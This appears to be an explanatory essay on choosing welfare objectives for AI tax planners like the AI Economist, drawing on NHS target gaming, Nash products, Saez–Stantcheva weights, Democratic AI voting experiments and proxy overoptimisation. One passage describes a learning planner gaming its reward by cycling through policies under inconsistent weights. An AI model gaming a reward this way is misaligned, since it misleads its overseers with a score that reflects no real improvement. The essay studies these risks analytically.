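| False reporting | Ambulance services "corrected" response times to under eight minutes | Evidence in a third of services |
| False reporting | Hospitals wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, in some cases apparently on purpose | Nine organisations, nearly 6,000 patient records |
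| Changed behaviour | Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours | Unknown |
| Changed behaviour | Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured | Widespread, according to doctors' surveys |
| Neglect | A hospital delayed follow-up eye appointments to meet a target for new patients | At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years |

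Some of the false reporting was visible in a graph of ambulance response times. The number of calls should fall smoothly as response times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. A check like this would not have found the harm to the eye patients, because the hospital did see its new patients on time. That harm came to light only because staff had filled in incident forms.

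Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the figures systematically. In patient surveys, the share who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96 per cent. That was probably too high, but patients, who had no stake in the star ratings, also reported an improvement.

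False reporting alone cannot easily explain the gap between England and its neighbours on the longest waits. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. The health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins later had no doubt that the targets worked, and wrote that English waits fell "sharply and steadily". LSE quotes him in a brochure about the influence of Bevan's research.

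The benefit was narrower than the star ratings implied. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult critical care. The ambulance service sometimes gave patients with urgent needs a lower priority than less serious cases that fell into the targeted category. The targets reduced waiting, which patients cared about, but it was a mistake to treat waiting as a measure of a hospital's overall quality.

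Bevan and Hood also describe two kinds of gaming from Soviet factories. Managers held down output when they expected next year's target to depend on it, and a fixed threshold gave good performers no reason to stay above it. English ambulance services seem to have aimed for the required 75 per cent and no more. Neither problem carries over to the AI Economist, because its score has no threshold and its planner gains from any improvement. The neglect of what isn't measured does carry over, because the score leaves out effort.

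### What an error does to a product

When a score is equality multiplied by output, a percentage error in either factor produces the same percentage error in the score. A government that overstates output by 15 per cent and uses a definition of income that makes equality look 7 per cent higher raises its score by about 23 per cent. With a weighted sum, an error in one component affects only that component's contribution to the total.

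A constant error does less harm than this suggests, because it leaves the ranking of policies the same. The error misleads a planner only if it changes with the policy. Norway's dividends are therefore a worse problem for a tax planner than a steady exaggeration of GDP, because the tax itself caused the change in measured inequality.

The result also depends on whether both factors use the same data. Suppose four people earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, and a new dividend tax leads the richest to keep 10 coins inside a company. Personal incomes are now 10, 20, 30 and 30. Measured equality rises from 0.67 to 0.74, while the total falls from 100 to 90. The AI Economist's score, which multiplies the two, stays at 66.7 because it gives no weight to the richest person's income above the second-richest person's.

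Real governments usually take output from the national accounts, which include profits that companies keep, and inequality from tax returns or surveys, which often leave those profits out. With these sources, measured output is still 100 but measured equality is 0.74, so the score rises to 74.1. A planner would credit the tax with an 11 per cent improvement, although nobody had become richer or poorer.

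## Other ways to choose the objective

The main alternatives to the product each correct at least one of its faults, and each can go wrong in its own way. A quick test is whether they can tell apart the three societies of four agents that the product scores equally:

| Objective | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 1,000 | 0, 40, 40, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Inverse-income-weighted utility | 11.7 | 13.4 | −1.3 |
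| Product of utilities (fourth root) | 13.0 | 27.7 | 0 |
| Majority vote against the equal society | – | Wins 1–0 | Wins 3–1 |
| Total coins, if everyone has at least 10 | 80 | 1,060 | Ruled out |

The two utility rows use the agents' own formula for the value of money and assume that nobody has worked. In the voting row, agents vote for whichever society gives them more coins and abstain if both give them the same number. Every alternative separates the three societies, but majority voting ranks the society with a destitute agent above the equal one.

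### Utility instead of money

Inverse-income-weighted utility, the AI Economist's second objective, subtracts the disutility of labour, the most serious omission from the product. But its weights depend on how many coins agents have, not on how well off they are. Suppose the agent with 1,000 coins has done 260 units of labour. Its utility is then about 4, compared with about 12 for each agent that has 20 coins and hasn't worked. It is the worst-off agent, but its weight is a fiftieth of any other agent's. A planner could overwork high earners while barely lowering this score, at least until they refused to work.

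Another option is the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's utilities together. It comes from John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems. Its main advantage is that it does not require a common unit of utility. Doubling one agent's utilities gives that agent twice the influence on a sum, but it doubles the Nash product for every society being compared, so their ranking stays the same.

This is useful because utility is hard to compare between people. Kasy (2024) explains in *The Political Economy of AI* that a person's choices can show how much money a change is worth to them. Someone who is indifferent between two apples and 3 euros values the apples at 3 euros. But the choice does not show whether 3 euros matter more to that person than to somebody else.

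The Nash product still needs a zero point for each agent, and the zero in the agents' own utility formula is a bad choice because an agent that has worked hard for little money can have negative utility. If two agents have a utility of −10 and two have 10, the product is 10,000. Lowering the first pair to −20 raises the product to 40,000. The designer therefore has to measure utility from a level below which nobody will fall. The table uses the utility of an agent with no coins as the zero point.

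The choice of zero point is an ethical one. If zero is each agent's utility without any tax, the planner cannot leave anyone worse off than under the free market, which rules out most redistribution. If zero is the utility of an idle agent with no coins, the planner can tax the rich heavily. The zero point of the income scale caused a similar problem in the Human Development Index.

The designer of a simulation knows everyone's utility because they wrote the formula for it. For real people, Kasy describes two substitutes. One, following the philosopher John Rawls, is a list of resources that help people achieve whatever they want, such as income, health and civil rights. The other is Sen's notion of capabilities, the options that people effectively have. Both are easier to compare between people than utility, but a planner could raise a score based on either without making anyone happier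 with their life.

### Weights on small gains

A planner can also do without a total score. In *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) propose judging small reforms to an existing tax. For each reform that leaves revenue unchanged, the planner works out every person's gain or loss in money, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. The tax is optimal if no such reform has a positive total.

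The gains take effort into account, so people who work harder for slightly more money do not count as much better off. The weights can express ideas of fairness that a formula based on income alone would miss. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (Sher, 2021) lists several of Saez and Stantcheva's examples. Libertarian weights rise with the tax a person already pays. Other weights depend on how much someone would have worked without taxes, or on their income rank among people from a similar background. All of them fit into the Saez formula, so the AI Economist's Saez tax could have used them.

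In the formal version of the approach, every weight is positive, so even the richest agent's gains count. An optimal tax is also efficient in a limited sense, because no small change that keeps revenue the same could help some people without harming others. But the table omits this method because it does not score whole societies.

Sher objects that the small comparisons can contradict one another. As an invented illustration, suppose that each agent has a libertarian weight equal to the tax it pays, and that A pays 30 coins and B pays 10.

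1. A reform makes A better off by 1 coin and B worse off by 2, with the missing coin lost because people work less. The weighted change is 30 − 20 = +10, so the reform is an improvement.
2. The planner raises A's marginal rate and lowers B's, and adjusts their fixed payments so that both are exactly as well off as before. A now earns less and pays 10 coins, while B earns more and pays 30. Nobody has gained or lost, so the weights treat the change as neutral.
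3. A reform makes B better off by 1 coin and A worse off by 2. The weighted change is again +10.
4. The planner reverses step 2.

Both agents are now 1 coin worse off than at the start, although every step was neutral or an improvement. Restoring the original tax would make both better off, so that also counts as an improvement, and it returns the planner to the starting point.

Sher proves that cycles like this arise whenever the weights lack a utilitarian structure, which is exactly when the approach goes beyond standard theory. They can occur among taxes that differ only slightly and raise the same revenue. Any consistent ranking of taxes must therefore conflict with the comparisons such weights imply for at least one pair.

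A learning planner could exploit inconsistent weights by repeating a cycle. The AI Economist rewards its planner for changes in a score, so the rewards sum to zero if the planner returns to where it started. With inconsistent weights they would not, and the planner in the example would collect more than 20 points on every circuit without improving anything. The risk is smaller for a parliament considering one small reform.

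One defence is that the planner needs weights only at the current tax. Sher replies that if the current tax is not optimal, the planner has to examine others, and the contradictions return. Sher instead suggests a total score that trades people's well-being against other values, such as libertarian rights. Its rankings would be consistent, but it could rank a policy above one that everyone prefers. Kaplow and Shavell see this as a reason to reject such values, while Sher sees it as a reason to reconsider the Pareto principle.

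### A planner trained to win votes

A designer can ask people which policy they prefer, rather than write down an ethical formula. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes.

Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, they received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player, called the head, received 10 coins a round. The other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the game.

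Koster and colleagues began with three rules from political philosophy. To see how they differ, suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins grow to 27.2.

| Rule | What it rewards | Head receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing; all shares are equal | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
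| Liberal egalitarian | Share of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, because people could keep their coins and still collect a share of the fund. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, which preserved the head's advantage. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the head did not. That rule returns less to the head than the head puts in, as in the table's example.

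Koster and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, and used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won the imitators' votes. They tested it on new players, added the new data, and repeated the process. The final rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

New groups played one game under the learned rule and another under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final round for additional pay. The learned rule won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it won 47 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, and the difference from half could easily be chance.

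Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63 per cent preferred the learned rule. The human referees were less inclined to penalise the head player for contributing little, and they did not reward poorer players enough for giving generously.

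If players vote, the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh equality against output. Players can also consider whatever matters to them, including any effort the game involves. But a vote is also a proxy, because it records which of two options a person prefers but not by how much. Three people who each gain a little can therefore outvote one person for whom the result is a disaster, as happens in the table.

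The experiment provides little evidence about that danger. Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When the head started with more, this planner mostly paid the three poorer players and neglected the head. It lost to the main rule, which won 57 per cent of votes overall, because the head stopped contributing and everyone became poorer. But the neglected minority in this case was rich and could hurt the others by withholding coins, which a destitute minority could not do.

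Majority preferences can also go round in circles. Suppose that three agents must choose between these divisions of 100 coins:

| Division | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Y | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Two of the three agents prefer Y to X, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Z, so majority rule produces a cycle. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem goes beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no method that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. A designer can avoid this result by using information about how strongly people feel, but that requires comparing utilities between people. Koster and colleagues' contests compared two rules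 at a time, so their result does not show that the learned rule would beat every other rule.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, describes two later projects. One trained a planner in a slow outer loop while simulated players adapted to each rule in a fast inner loop. The resulting rule also worked with people. The other, HCMD-zero, needed no existing rules to compete against. It began with two copies of a random rule, collected people's votes, trained models on those votes to imitate the voters, and used the models to improve the rule. After about seven rounds, people preferred the result to strong human-designed rules.

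Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods is guaranteed to withstand strategic players. People who know that a planner will learn from their behaviour may try to influence what it learns, for example by refusing to contribute until the rule favours them. They also warn of the tyranny of the majority and note that training on votes leaves out deliberation and institutions, which are a large part of what makes a democracy work.

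### Weights inferred from past decisions

If a government's past choices reflect its priorities, a planner can try to infer the weights from those choices. The AI Economist team did this in a later study of Covid-19, using governments' restrictions to infer how they had weighed health against the economy. As Tacchetti and colleagues describe it, the simulation combined a model of infection with an economic model in which lockdowns caused unemployment, and the planner looked for a policy that would limit deaths without reducing employment too much.

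This removes one arbitrary choice, because the designer does not have to decide how many jobs a life is worth. But the same decision can fit many objectives. Suppose a government in the flat-tax model sets a rate of 50 per cent in a society with a Gini index of 0.4. These are all possible explanations:

| Assumed elasticity of income | What the government counts | Weights that explain a 50% tax |
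|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Coins | Gini weights |
| 0.25 | Utility | About five eighths of the way from equal weights to Gini weights |
| 0.4 | Utility | Gini weights |

We cannot tell from the tax rate alone whether the government ignored effort, cared less about inequality or thought that people respond more strongly to taxes. The government may also have misjudged the effects of its policy, in which case we would mistake its error for a goal when we infer the weights. This is a particular risk with pandemic restrictions, because governments chose them while knowing little about the virus.

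Kasy interprets the weights inferred from a policy as a measure of effective social power, since they show whose interests the policy serves. On that view, a planner that adopts these weights builds the influence of lobbyists into its objective. If a group won a tax break last year, the planner would give that group's interests more weight when setting future taxes.

### Floors and separate measures

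A designer who mainly worries about destitution can set a floor, such as a minimum income, and maximise something else among the outcomes that meet it. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) discusses an early version from 1953, in which the economist Clifford Hildreth suggested that society could treat ethically unacceptable outcomes as if they were impossible and choose among the rest. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) mentions a guaranteed minimum level of utility as one goal a planner might adopt.

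A floor of 10 coins rules out the society in which one agent has nothing. It also separates four agents holding 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins from four holding 5, 25, 35 and 35, which the product scores equally. But the floor gives the planner no reason to raise anybody far above it. If the planner maximises total coins, it prefers 10, 10, 10 and 1,000 to 200, 200, 200 and 400. English ambulance services treated their 75 per cent target similarly.

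A floor on coins can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Like the product, it does not measure effort, so a planner could meet it by making poor agents work to exhaustion. A guaranteed payment to everyone, whether or not they work, avoids that problem but costs revenue. If a society produces too little to pay for the floor, every policy fails and the planner needs another rule for choosing among them. In Gather-Trade-Build this would happen at the start of every run, when nobody has any coins.

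A designer who sets several floors must also decide which takes priority when they conflict. Manski complains that philosophers who give rights priority over other goals seldom rank the rights against each other. He finds a similar gap in a 2023 report by the American National Academies. The committee treated emission cuts as a constraint and wanted to promote equity, employment and health within it, but did not say what to do if those goals conflicted.

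Reporting several measures separately, such as total coins, the poorest agent's coins and total labour, keeps the trade-offs visible. The society with 20, 20, 20 and 1,000 coins does at least as well as the equal society on both money measures, and its labour figure would show whether somebody had worked themselves to exhaustion. Neither the equal society nor the one with 0, 40, 40 and 40 beats the other on both money measures, so someone has to choose between them. Separate measures therefore suit a parliament better than a learning algorithm, which needs a single reward or a rule for combining several.

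In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Neth notes that machine-learning researchers sometimes require a system to do well on a set of proxies. This does not help with anything important that all the proxies leave out.

### Less optimisation

Another response is to keep an imperfect objective but pursue it less hard. Neth argues for this, starting from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that a sufficiently powerful optimiser drives everything its proxy leaves out to the lowest possible level. They concluded that this is harmful by assuming that value can fall without limit. Neth thinks this assumption is too strong, because a proxy can fail badly even if value has a lower limit.

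Neth substitutes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if people currently have some of an omitted good and every feasible world with as little of it as possible would be worse than the current one. Free time is a plausible example. Most people have some, and a society with none might be worse than today's, however rich it was. If so, a planner that drove free time to its minimum would eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. A tax planner may not be able to do this, since people can stop working.

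The practical advice is to stop when well-being starts to fall, even if the score is still rising. In the earlier model of identical people, a planner that cuts a tax to raise the number of coins improves well-being until the tax reaches zero, then reduces it by subsidising work. If the planner asked people every year whether their lives had improved, it could stop near the peak without measuring how much they dislike effort.

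This is much harder in real societies, as Neth acknowledges. Harm may appear only after a delay, and people's lives may get worse for reasons unrelated to the policy. People also disagree about whether things are getting worse. In the society with two income groups, a wage subsidy helps the rich group and hurts the poor one, so judging the overall change requires a way to weigh one group against the other. Early stopping therefore still needs a welfare function, though a rough one may be enough to notice a disaster.

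The planner could also change its proxy over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can work if the proxy always includes the features that currently matter most and least, and everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that a planner able to measure every feature, and how much each one matters, would hardly need a proxy.

A more practical version is to choose policies that do reasonably well under several metrics. In the two-group society, with an elasticity of 1, the subsidy that maximises the money score achieves only 44 per cent of the best possible utility score. The tax that maximises the utility score achieves 82 per cent of the best possible money score. A tax of about 9 per cent achieves about 93 per cent of the best possible score on both metrics, so a designer who couldn't decide between the two objectives would lose little by choosing that tax.

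This works because the two metrics have different flaws. If both left out effort, their agreement would not be reassuring. The percentages depend on each scale's zero point, so someone who wanted a particular tax could move the result toward it by changing a scale or adding a metric. Stopping short of the best score helps most when a few schedules have extremely large errors, as in the earlier power-law example.

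### Who should choose

Each of these methods requires somebody to choose a zero point, a set of voters, a floor or a list of metrics. According to Manski, Paul Samuelson argued in 1947 that economists may properly study the consequences of a value judgement whether or not they share it. Society supplies the welfare function, and the economist works out which policies score best on it.

Society rarely supplies a welfare function. The American Constitution refers to the general welfare twice without defining it, and Manski writes that economists have had to guess at the function. He accepts that guessing can be useful if economists rely on evidence about people's preferences as well as on what they can calculate. But he worries that some economists choose a function because it supports policies they already favour, and then present the result as science.

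Manski also thinks economists assume too much about what people want. In the standard model of income taxes, people care only about their own consumption and leisure, as do the agents in Gather-Trade-Build. Real people may also care about how income is distributed, whether the government acts rightly, and how society combines their preferences. Manski wants welfare functions to include such views. They would then represent people more faithfully, but people also disagree about how to combine preferences, and somebody would need a way to combine their conflicting views on that.

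Rosenfeld and Xu leave the choice of objective to a social planner, a real or imaginary figure who represents society's preferences. They point out that giving everyone equal weight is itself a value judgement about how benefits should be distributed. The same is true of multiplying equality by productivity with no exponent on either.

Kasy is more concerned with who has the power to set the objective. An AI system maximises one measurable objective, while people have conflicting ones, so almost any system creates winners and losers. He argues that a company that maximises profit will consider other people's welfare only when doing so is compatible with profit, whatever the ethics of its engineers. He proposes democratic control over algorithms' objectives and over the data and computing power needed to pursue them. He thinks the people affected by an algorithm's decisions should have a say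 at many levels, not only in national elections.

Manski addresses what the welfare function should be, while Kasy addresses who controls it. A welfare function that matched citizens' preferences perfectly would achieve little if the algorithm's owner could ignore it, and a democratic assembly could still adopt a bad formula. Koster and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference, because players chose between the rules by majority vote, but the researchers chose the game, the players and the voting method.

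Neth's criticism of proxies applies whoever is in charge. A utility function that captured everything people value would be too complicated to write down, so any function we can write down is a proxy that may fail when optimized hard enough. Neth therefore defends moving the goalposts, that is, replacing a measure once its flaws become clear. A legislature that gave a planner a welfare metric would need to keep the power to change it, even while the planner's score was still rising.
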